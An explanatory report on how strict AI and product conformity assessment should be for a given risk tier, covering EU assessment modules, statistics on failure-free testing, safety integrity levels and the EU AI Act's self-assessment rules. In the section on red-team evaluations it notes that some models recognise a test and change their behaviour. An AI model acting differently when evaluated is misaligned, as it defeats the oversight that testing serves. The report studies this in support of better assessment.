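# Matching the strictness of AI assessment to the level of risk claimed

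## What a risk tier is and what it can require

Legislators usually sort the products they regulate into levels of risk, and some AI companies do the same with their own models. Each of these levels is a risk tier, such as "high risk" under the European Union's AI Act, "Class III" for medical devices, or "Critical" in some AI developers' safety policies.

Checking a product takes money, time and expertise, and products differ greatly in the harm they can do. If regulators examined every kettle as closely as a heart valve, they would run out of examiners and keep kettles off the shelves for years. Giving heart valves only the checks a kettle gets would save a lot of money, but people would die from faulty valves. So legislators estimate how badly a kind of product could hurt someone and how likely that is, and they require more of makers whose products are in the higher tiers.

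What "more" consists of is a separate decision, and the name of the tier does not settle it. Legislators can call a product high risk and then ask its maker for a folder of documents and a signature. They can also use the same two words and bar the product from sale until strangers have taken it apart. Comparing rules therefore needs a word for how demanding an assessment is, whatever the tier is called. That word is stringency, and it has four parts:

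1. Who checks. This may be the maker's own engineers, a private company that the maker hires, or a public authority.
2. What evidence the maker must show. A description of the design is cheap. Test results cost more, and data from real patients or users usually cost the most.
3. Whether release waits for the result. Some assessments must end before anyone may sell the product, while others run alongside sales or after them.
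4. What follows a failure. The assessor may be able to block the sale or force a recall, or may only be able to write a critical paragraph.

These parts can vary independently. An outside auditor may review only the developer's paperwork, and a developer may test its own product rigorously and honestly with no outside observer. A regulator that mentions only "third-party assessment" has specified just one of the four parts. Each later section on a regime covers all of them.

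### The European template

European Union product law covers this in unusual detail. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces how the drafters of the AI Act borrowed procedures from that law. It was written by staff of the German Accreditation Body, which vets German testing and certification firms. The template for most EU product laws is the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a set of model articles that legislators copy into the law for each kind of product, such as machinery, lifts or radio equipment. They are not obliged to do so, because the Decision's recitals describe only a political commitment and let legislators depart from the model if they give reasons.

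A law on this pattern starts with essential requirements, which state the result a product must achieve and leave the engineering details to others. For instance, the law might require a machine's guard to keep hands away from the blades without specifying the size of the gaps in the guard. Legislators are supposed to word each requirement precisely enough that it binds makers and an assessor can judge a product against it, even where no technical standard exists.

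The size of the gap belongs in a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standardisation body adopts at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product built to it meets the essential requirements it covers. This presumption of conformity helps makers a great deal, because they can point to a published document instead of arguing from first principles that a guard is safe enough. A maker may also ignore the standard and show another way that its product meets the requirements, but it must do the extra work itself.

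The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Orgalim, an association of Europe's technology industries, points out that a maker who follows a standard must still assess all the product's risks and work out which requirements and standards apply. A government that thinks a standard falls short can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its reference to the standard.

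The standard also has to exist. European bodies take six years on average to develop one, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Under some laws, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself when a standard is missing, and makers can use these in the same way to show that they comply. A political deal of June 2026 extends this power to more product laws, according to Ashton's *European product act* (2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The power lapses after 48 months, and the Commission may bypass the standardisation bodies only as a last resort.

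Conformity assessment means showing that a product meets the requirements that apply to it. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) explains that, for a high-risk system under the Act, these requirements concern matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Meeting the requirements is narrower than being safe, because a dangerous product can pass if the requirements leave out the danger. The Act's drafters acknowledged in a recital, quoted by Jacobs and colleagues, that machinery or medical devices containing AI may carry risks that the older requirements for those products never addressed.

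The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the product's compliance, and puts the letters CE on the product. No authority awards the CE marking, though a shopper could easily mistake it for an official seal of approval. The marking also shows little about who did the checking. If an outside body takes part in controlling production, its identification number follows the letters, but nothing on the product shows the involvement of a body that examined only the design.

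That outside body is called a notified body. It is an organisation, usually a private company, that a member state has authorised to assess a given kind of product and has reported, or "notified", to the Commission and the other member states. The other member states may raise doubts about its competence before it starts work. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, and several legal scholars have criticised this arrangement for handing public protection to firms under contract to the companies they assess. The main safeguard is accreditation, in which a public national body checks the notified body's competence and impartiality against technical standards. Weak notified bodies were one of the problems that the European Parliament and Council tried to fix in 2008. Until then, each product law had set its own criteria for these bodies, and the legislators recorded that this had not produced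 uniformly high performance.

### The menu from module A to module H

Legislators pick the assessment procedure from a menu of eight modules. Each covers the design of a product, its production, or both.

| Module | Stage | What the maker does | What a notified body does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, internal control | Design and production | Documents the design, controls production, signs the declaration | Nothing |
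| B, type examination | Design | Submits documents and usually a specimen | Examines the design and issues or refuses a certificate |
| C, conformity to type | Production | Makes sure that products match the type certified under B | Nothing |
| D, production quality assurance | Production | Runs a quality system for production and final testing | Approves and audits that system |
| E, product quality assurance | Production | Runs a quality system for final inspection and testing | Approves and audits that system |
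| F, product verification | Production | Submits its products for checking | Tests every product or a statistical sample |
| G, unit verification | Design and production | Submits each single unit | Examines and tests each unit |
| H, full quality assurance | Design and production | Runs a quality system from design to final testing | Approves and audits that system |

Modules C to F normally follow a type examination under B. C always does, so an outside body has already examined the product type, though none checks production. Several modules have variants. A1 and A2 add product tests or spot checks to internal control, and the maker may choose either a notified body or its own accredited in-house laboratory to oversee them. H1 adds an outside examination of the design to full quality assurance.

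The module letters do not run in order of strictness. Although H comes last, under plain H the notified body audits how a company works and need not examine each product's design as it would under B. Under G it tests the actual product but does not audit the company's quality system. Jacobs and colleagues see the lack of such an audit in modules B, C, F and G as a gap for AI, because it leaves out the maker's arrangements for monitoring a system after sale. Under H, by contrast, a badly designed product could pass because the company's processes are good. Europe's accreditation bodies recommend one competence standard for certifying products and, in several cases under module H, another for auditing management systems, along with a requirement for specific product knowledge.

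The European Parliament and Council describe assessment modules that run "from the least to the most stringent" and ask legislators to choose among them in proportion to the risk and the level of safety required. Legislators must consider whether a module suits the type of product and how well the assessment corresponds to the type and degree of risk. If they require an outside body to be involved, they must consider the maker's need to choose between product certification and quality assurance. They must also avoid modules that would be too burdensome for the risks in question.

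That is guidance for a judgement, and no table links a broken finger to module A or a death to module G. It also somewhat favours lighter procedures. The legislators believe that the maker knows the design best and should carry the duty of assessment. They warn expressly against procedures too heavy for the risk, but rely on the general criterion about type and degree of risk to rule out procedures that are too light. They also ask for easier conditions for custom-made products and small production runs.

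Sector laws do the same, sometimes with odd results. Makers of custom-made medical devices are mostly exempt from outside assessment, even for device classes that would normally require it. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs a diagnosis or treatment where a wrong decision could kill. Such software belongs to the highest class, yet no notified body has to assess it. The European Commission (2026) told Parliament that it was reviewing the assessment modules and expected to propose a revision in the third quarter of the year.

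### Two products with one label

A law might label two very different AI products "high risk". A city's housing office uses one to rank families waiting for a flat. The other monitors a factory press and stops it when a hand comes near.

The maker of the ranking program follows module A. Its engineers write up the design, test the program on data they picked themselves and find that it meets the requirements. A director signs the declaration on Thursday and the housing office gets the program on Friday. The program is assessed before release, but the maker sets the date. If the tests had gone badly, the engineers would have fixed the program or changed the tests, and only they would know which they had done.

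The maker of the press program has to go through module B and then module D. It sends its documents and a specimen to a notified body, whose engineers test the program with sleeves, gloves and poor lighting. The program misses a hand in a dark glove, so the notified body refuses the certificate. The maker can appeal, or fix the program and resubmit it, but cannot sell it in the meantime. Once the notified body issues a certificate, it keeps auditing production.

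Both programs carry the CE mark, and their makers' duties look much alike once the programs are on the market. Under the model articles, any maker with reason to think its product breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities at once if it presents a risk. The two cases differ almost entirely in what happened before the sale.

### Too little scrutiny and too much

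If the ranking program really is high risk, module A may well be too lenient for it. The harm falls on families ranked too low, who are unlikely to notice because nobody sees the list a better program would have produced. The housing office may also check the program less carefully because it assumes that somebody has already examined a product labeled "high risk".

Authorities can catch such errors later, through what EU law calls market surveillance, but they check very few products. Ashton reports that in 2024 they checked 102 products per million inhabitants, and that customs officers checked 82 of every million imports, down from 203 two years earlier. In spring 2025, authorities checked toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% of the products broke the rules, and that 84% of those tested in a laboratory were dangerous. Because the authorities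 chose products they already suspected, these figures don't give a failure rate for products in general. But they make it hard to justify a light check before sale on the ground that authorities will check afterwards.

Too much scrutiny also causes harm. The maker pays fees and waits, and a small firm may drop the product altogether, because an examination costs about the same whether the firm goes on to sell fifty copies or fifty thousand. Buyers go without something that might have been safer than what they use now. If the press program is good, presses run without its benefits while it waits in the queue. An engineer who spends a week examining something harmless also has less time to examine dangerous products. Heavy procedures give makers a reason to describe their products so that they fall into a lower tier, which can leave a risky product with less scrutiny than a moderate procedure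 would have given it.

Too much scrutiny is easier to notice than too little. A maker who faces too much can document what it cost and complain to a minister. People harmed by too little often cannot tell that an assessment would have helped, and no one can list the accidents that a stricter rule would have prevented.

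## How much evidence a claimed level of risk calls for

Suppose the maker of the press program claims that it misses a hand less than once in 1,000 times. Engineers at the notified body put a dummy hand in the press 100 times, and the press stops every time. This is weak evidence for the claim, because a program that missed one hand in 100, ten times the claimed limit, would still have a 37% chance of passing all 100 trials.

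### Counting clean trials

If a program fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want n large enough that a program with failure rate p, or a worse one, would rarely get through without a failure. By convention "rarely" means 5% of the time, which gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

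The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The engineers therefore need about 3/p trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the engineers need about 4.6/p trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
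| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Supporting a claimed failure rate ten times lower takes a test ten times as long. A 95% confidence level means that a program whose failure rate is p, the claimed limit, would fail the test 19 times out of 20. People often misread it as a 95% chance that a program that has passed is better than p, but that chance also depends on how good such programs usually are.

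The test can also fail a program that is better than its maker claims. One that misses a hand once in 2,000 times, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a miss. A longer test that tolerates a few failures would be fairer. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) shows how to size such a test to limit both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one. However, testers usually need a great deal of time to collect that many labelled test cases.

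If the press does miss a hand, the engineers will want to fix the fault, but fixing it gives them a new program. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that the count then goes back to zero unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount.

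### Where AI systems break the assumptions

The formula holds only if each trial is independent of the others, the test inputs match those of real use, the chance of failure stays constant and the testers notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, take "match" to mean that the two sets of inputs follow an identical distribution. They describe a developer who assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals, but the software soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. No number of trials without the jammer would have revealed the problem. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles leap days. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs perfectly for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020.

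All four conditions are hard to meet for AI systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to tests in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model. Seven of eight widely used public test sets had at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of one harmful answer in 100. The largest had 2,100, which is too few to rule out one in 1,000.

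Those counts also overstate the amount of testing. Test writers build many prompts from the same templates, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse its near-copies. If 3,000 prompts come in families of 25, and answers within a family correlate at only 0.1, then by Kaur's correction the full set provides about as much information as 880 independent prompts.

The test inputs don't match real use either. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The test prompts may still be close to what real attackers type, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Some models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour. When that happens, a test that finds no problems shows only how the model behaves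 during testing.

Adding prompts is often an inefficient way to get more evidence. In Kaur's example, a skilled attacker's campaign would get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers. But the whole campaign counts as a single trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the answers to the earlier ones. The 90% figure also has to come from trying the method on a model that has the dangerous ability. AI companies often build such models, but according to Kaur they almost never publish the success rate.

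A developer can fix or plan for the kinds of failure it has seen, so the remaining concern is the kinds it has not seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for when to stop testing. After each test session, the rule gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. Developers can check the limit as often as they like and stop once it is low enough. Ordinary confidence limits don't allow this, because a developer who keeps checking will eventually stop when chance has made the limit too low. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, the rule gave tighter limits than standard methods did. In its basic form it needs independent sessions drawn from real use, though Li and colleagues extend it to other inputs and to imperfect automatic grading.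 The rule does not measure how severe a new kind of failure would be, which a developer still has to consider.

### Levels tied to a rate

The tiers in the previous section have names but no numbers. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, attaches numbers to its levels. Such a function might stop a machine when somebody opens its guard. Engineers assign each function one of four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, based on how much it must reduce the risk. If a function has to act no more than about once a year, the level sets its chance of failing when needed. Otherwise, the level sets its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

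| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
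| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 30,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

The figures in the last two columns follow Ladkin and Littlewood, and are the minimum needed to show that a function has reached the band. An annex to the standard, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, gives figures ten times as high, which are enough to show that a function has reached the strict end of the band.

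A scheme like this is valuable because its claims can turn out to be false. A function that fails once in 50 demands is not SIL 3, whereas "high risk" is only a label. But Ladkin and Littlewood note that nobody has to demonstrate the required failure rate for the software part of a function. The standard instead recommends more rigorous development methods at higher levels. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that specialists still disagreed about what following those methods proves. "SIL 4 software" may therefore mean only that its developers used the methods recommended for SIL 4.

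The standard's third edition should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. A draft published by the British standards body BSI sorts AI techniques into classes and covers the second class only in combination with extra requirements from another document.

### Claims too strong to test

The most demanding claims in safety engineering go beyond what anyone can test. An often-quoted requirement for passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that this is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official figure leaves out software faults, but they argue that it has to include them if it comes from a proper analysis of the risk.

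They then consider someone who starts with no opinion about the software. For that person, after any period without failure, the chance of getting through another period of the same length is one half. Engineers would therefore need a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion. They can start from a favourable opinion instead, but then their conclusion rests almost entirely on that opinion. Engineers who test for 1,000 hours and want to conclude that the program will probably run for a million must more or less believe it before they begin.

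In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined whether running many copies at once would help, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. The wait is much shorter for a program that receives one input a day in use, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. They would then wait about 16 months with one copy. But flight control software takes ten or more inputs every second in use, so testing at that speed would save no time.

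Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns, because common faults show up early and the ones left behind are rare and hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that by the 40th failure of a command and control system, testers had run it for 22 times its average time between failures at that point. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, and in their 2011 paper Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate far more testing. The doubt then shifts to the simulator and to the program that decides whether each answer was right. They also say that the strongest claim anyone can support depends on the system and the evidence, and that their work is often misread as setting a universal limit of about one failure in 10,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*,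 shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that where they can, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

When testing cannot provide enough evidence, engineers use other kinds. Aviation relies mostly on process. Its software standard, DO-178C, sets out how to develop and verify software but gives no guidance on predicting failure rates, because its writers did not trust the available methods. Daniels and Tudor agree with them. Littlewood and Strigini are less comfortable relying on process. By their formula, a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten has about a 92% chance of succeeding again, which is far too low for an aircraft.

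Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. This would give very high reliability if the versions failed independently, but they do not. In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are hard for every team. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its formal description, but the description may leave out something about the real world.

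The soundest approach is probably to rely less on the software. At the time of the 1993 paper, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate protection. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, and a test of that size is large but feasible.

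### What a passed check is worth

Most assessments run far fewer than 30,000 trials, so a system that passes may still have a serious defect. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it does. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 systems have a serious defect, and that a check never fails a sound system. A light check that catches one in five defective systems passes the other 80 and all 900 sound ones, so 80 of the 980 systems that pass, or 8.2%, are defective. A stricter check that catches four in five passes only 20 defective systems, which lowers the share to 2.2%.

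In general, if d is the share of defective systems and s is the share of defects that the check catches, the share of defective systems among those that pass is

d(1 − s) / (d(1 − s) + 1 − d)

After the light check, a buyer knows little more than before.

A test's chance of catching a fault depends on how often the fault appears. A test of 300 trials has a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears once in 100 trials, a 26% chance if it appears once in 1,000, and a 3% chance if it appears once in 10,000.

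The number of sound systems the check fails also matters. If the stricter check wrongly failed four in five sound systems, 20 defective and 180 sound ones would pass, and the share of defective systems among those that pass would be back at 10%. Repeating a weak check is not a safe way to make up for its weakness. Two independent light checks would bring the share down to 6.6%, but a second assessor using the same methods will tend to miss the same defects.

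### When a stricter check pays

A stricter check is worth having when

probability of a defect × extra chance of finding it × harm avoided

is greater than the extra cost of the check and the delay. In the example, 10% of systems are defective and the stricter check finds 60 percentage points more of the defects. If a defect would do €5 million of harm, the stricter check prevents an average of €300,000 of harm per system. It pays if the fees, the lost sales and the benefits that users miss while they wait come to less than that. If only 1% of systems are defective, the figure falls to €30,000, and the lighter check may be the better choice.

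If the maker can sell a system that fails the check, the harm avoided may be zero. The probability of a defect is usually the hardest term to estimate, because nobody knows it until somebody has checked a good number of systems.

Kaur uses similar reasoning to set the size of a test. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. A clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means one harmful answer in 100 and "acceptable" means half that rate, the test needs 915 prompts. It needs 9,204 if "unsafe" means one in 1,000, and 92,097 if it means one in 10,000, with "acceptable" still half the unsafe rate. These numbers are larger than those from the rule of three because the test must tell two similar rates apart and the regulator wants stronger evidence.

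### Who has to prove it

Often nobody has run enough trials to show which risk tier a system belongs in. The assigned tier then depends on who has the burden of proof, because a rule can treat a system as low risk until somebody shows that it is high risk, or as high risk until somebody rules that out.

Suppose a rule counts a program as high risk if it makes a serious error more than once in 1,000 uses, and the maker has run 300 trials without one. If programs are low risk by default, this one stays in the low tier because there is no evidence that it exceeds the limit. If they are high risk by default, it stays in the high tier until the maker has run 3,000 trials without a serious error, because 300 rule out only error rates of one in 100 or higher.

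The default risk level also affects how much evidence anyone collects. If a product is considered low risk by default, its maker has little reason to test it, since the results can only raise the risk level. A high-risk default gives the maker a good reason to test, but also a reason to choose easy test inputs, so someone else needs to check how it chose them.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, uses the second approach for control systems at hazardous industrial sites. If an operator does not treat a control system as safety-related, it can claim a failure rate no better than one in 100,000 hours. If the operator relies on a better figure to show that the risk is tolerable, the system becomes safety-related and the operator has to demonstrate its reliability. AI developers sometimes put the burden of proof on themselves, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that a model belonged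 in a higher tier.

Treating systems as high risk by default will keep some systems in the high tier even though they meet their claims. The press program that is twice as good as its maker claims would usually fail a test of 2,995 trials and stay there. This drawback is easiest to justify where a missed defect would do far more harm than a delay. For very rare harms, no practical number of trials will move a system out of the high tier, and Kaur recommends that developers say so and name the other evidence they rely on. When nobody can show that a system meets its requirement, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say its owners can use it with limited confidence, keep it out of use, or accept a weaker requirement, at least at first. They regard the last as a political decision about how much risk is acceptable, and would rather people argued about it openly than overstated the technical evidence.

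## The EU AI Act: high-risk systems assessed by their own makers

The European Union's AI Act assigns a system to a risk tier based on what it is for. A program can count as high risk without anyone measuring how often it fails, and it stays in that tier however many trials it passes. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires openness about others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest alone.

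Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. If a software firm sells employers a tool that ranks applicants by their CVs, the firm is the provider and each employer is a deployer.

### Two ways into the tier

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that European law already regulates, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under the original text, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 6 AI Act*, an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The high-risk classification therefore depends on an existing duty of outside assessment.

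The AI Act treats AI medical devices as high risk if an outside body must assess them. European device law requires this for medium-risk devices as well as high-risk ones, so an AI system can be high risk under the Act and medium risk under device law. A recital to the Act acknowledges this.

Much then depends on what counts as a safety component. The Act's original definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the European Union's legislators concluded that this definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked putting too many systems in the high-risk tier. They kept both criteria but narrowed the first, so a component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health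 and safety. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of things like convenience, performance or quality control no longer counts, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still does.

A lift company might use one AI program to decide which car answers a call and another to set how hard the doors close. The first is not a safety component, because its failure only makes people wait longer. The second is a safety component if a fault in it could crush somebody's arm, even if the company describes it as a comfort feature. The failure test therefore provides most of the protection, since the way a provider describes a program's purpose does not affect what happens when the program breaks.

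A product also no longer triggers the tier if it needs outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The legislators moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope too, so machinery law will set the AI requirements for systems like the press program.

Annex III is the other way in, and it needs no product law. It names particular uses in eight areas:

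1. Biometrics
2. Critical infrastructure
3. Education
4. Employment
5. Access to essential services, including benefits and credit
6. Law enforcement
7. Migration and border control
8. Courts and democratic processes

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places CV screening in point 4(a). Legislators listed employment because these systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

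### The exemption that providers apply to themselves

Article 6(3) lets a provider take an Annex III system out of the tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions. In recruitment, they might look like this:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
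- It improves something a person has already done, such as the tone of a letter that a recruiter has drafted.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement. It might flag that a recruiter's recent choices differ from earlier ones.
- It prepares material for an assessment, for example by translating CVs.

No system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as how well they are likely to perform at work. The CV tool does this when it ranks applicants, so it stays high risk.

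Suppose, as a harder case, that the firm also sells a program that reads each CV, works out the applicant's years of experience and moves everyone with fewer than five to a separate folder. The firm could call this a narrow procedural task, because the employer chose the five-year rule. An applicant rejected because the program failed to count part-time years would disagree. Before the program goes on sale, the firm alone decides whether the task counts as narrow and procedural.

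The firm has to write down its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and hand over the written assessment if an authority asks. Until legislators amended the Act in July 2026, the database entry also had to summarise the grounds for the exemption and list the countries where the system was on sale. A journalist or trade union can still see which condition the firm relies on, but not why the firm thinks it applies. The EU's stated reason for the change is proportionality, since exempt systems pose no significant risk. That holds only if the firm judged its own system correctly, which the summary helped outsiders check.

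An authority that doubts an exemption can examine the system and order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those requirements. The Commission can add, change or remove the conditions for exemption if it has concrete and reliable evidence, but it may not lower the overall level of protection.

### How well people classify their own systems

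Since providers classify the risk of their own products, it matters whether they can do it reliably. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the Act's rules into a web questionnaire, with legal experts checking the logic, and gave it to 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified real projects, including a camera system that detects fights on trains, while researchers watched. The other 67 worked alone.

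In a follow-up survey of the observed group, half said they felt confident using the tool without help. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of these named the question behind Article 6(1), which asks whether another EU law requires outside assessment. Answering it properly takes knowledge of about 20 product laws and their procedures, which few engineers have. To decide whether their system was banned, several people in the observed group considered how somebody might misuse it instead of its intended purpose, which often led them to the wrong answer.

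The observed group also had trouble with the term "safety component", partly because machinery law defines it differently. The 2026 amendment may help, but providers will still need to know the product laws.

Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence but did not have two people classify the same system independently, so their results cannot show how often two firms would put the same program in different tiers. They also tested a favourable case, in which people had definitions, examples and an expert's contact details. Only 9% of those working alone looked up the expert, although they rated having one as very helpful.

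Hanif and colleagues found early signs that people without legal training could classify systems with a decision tree, though the study used a draft of the Act. Hupont examined a range of biometric systems and found that some did not fit clearly into one category.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) tested whether people agree about the requirements in the high-risk rules by having four raters independently sort all 87 by type. The paper warns that agreement among people with the same professional background shows that they are consistent, not that they have read the law correctly. The same caution would apply to a company whose staff all classified a system the same way.

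### Internal control, step by step

Once a system is in the tier, Article 43 determines who assesses it. For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, providers must use internal control, which involves no outside body. A provider may hire an auditor anyway, but the audit has no legal role in the procedure. The steps are short enough to give in full, as they appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, on a website that reproduces the Act:

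1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the essential requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match that documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system. This procedure is close to module A but adds a quality system, which the provider also checks itself.

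The essential requirements oblige the provider to test the system, although none of the three steps mentions testing. The provider must test against measures and thresholds it has set in advance and keep the reports in its documentation. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions, but it sets no figure.

This leaves the firm with many choices about the CV tool. It might decide that the tool should wrongly reject no more than 20% of suitable applicants in any age group. Its test set contains 40 suitable applicants over 60, and the tool rejects eight of them, or 20%. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The data must be sufficiently representative, but no rule specifies how many older applicants that takes. A careful firm would collect more CVs, but a firm in a hurry could record the result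 as within the threshold, and no outsider would review that record before the sale.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, list practical checks for each of the Act's main requirements. They divide these into controls, which are procedures and records, and tests, which measure what the system does. For robustness, five of the seven checks are tests, such as putting the system under extreme load. For human oversight, all seven are controls, such as confirming that a person can take over. A provider using this list could document an override button without finding out whether busy recruiters use it.

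The provider also decides when to repeat the assessment. A substantial modification requires a new one, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. This distinction is hard to apply to AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little supervision. A recruitment agent, for example, might screen CVs, interview applicants by chat and send the rejection emails. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Under internal control, the provider would have to reach that conclusion about its own product.

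### Where an outside body comes in

| System | Outside assessment before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as CV screening | None | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, point 1, biometrics | Required unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is high risk through a product law | Depends on the product law, with an extra condition for makers who avoid it by following standards | 2 August 2028 |

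High-risk biometric systems include those that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. A provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the essential requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

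Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the provider's quality system and technical documentation, and has access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. If other means of checking the system have failed, it can ask for access to the trained model. It can refuse a certificate, and if the training data are the reason, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After issuing a certificate, it continues to audit the quality system.

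Some providers cannot freely choose their assessor. The 2026 amendment put the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, with several exceptions, and systems built into very large online platforms. If such a system needs outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission and pays for the assessment. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body does it badly.

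Some product laws, including the one on toys, let a maker skip assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. According to Recital 20 of the European Union's amending regulation, adding high-risk AI to a product does not take that choice away. A system can therefore be classed as high-risk because its product is subject to outside assessment, and still be sold without that assessment.

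The maker may skip the notified body only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's essential requirements. If these are still missing when the rules apply, a maker whose toy contains high-risk AI would have to use a notified body. Outside assessment is therefore the fallback for both products and biometrics, and it will become less common as standards appear.

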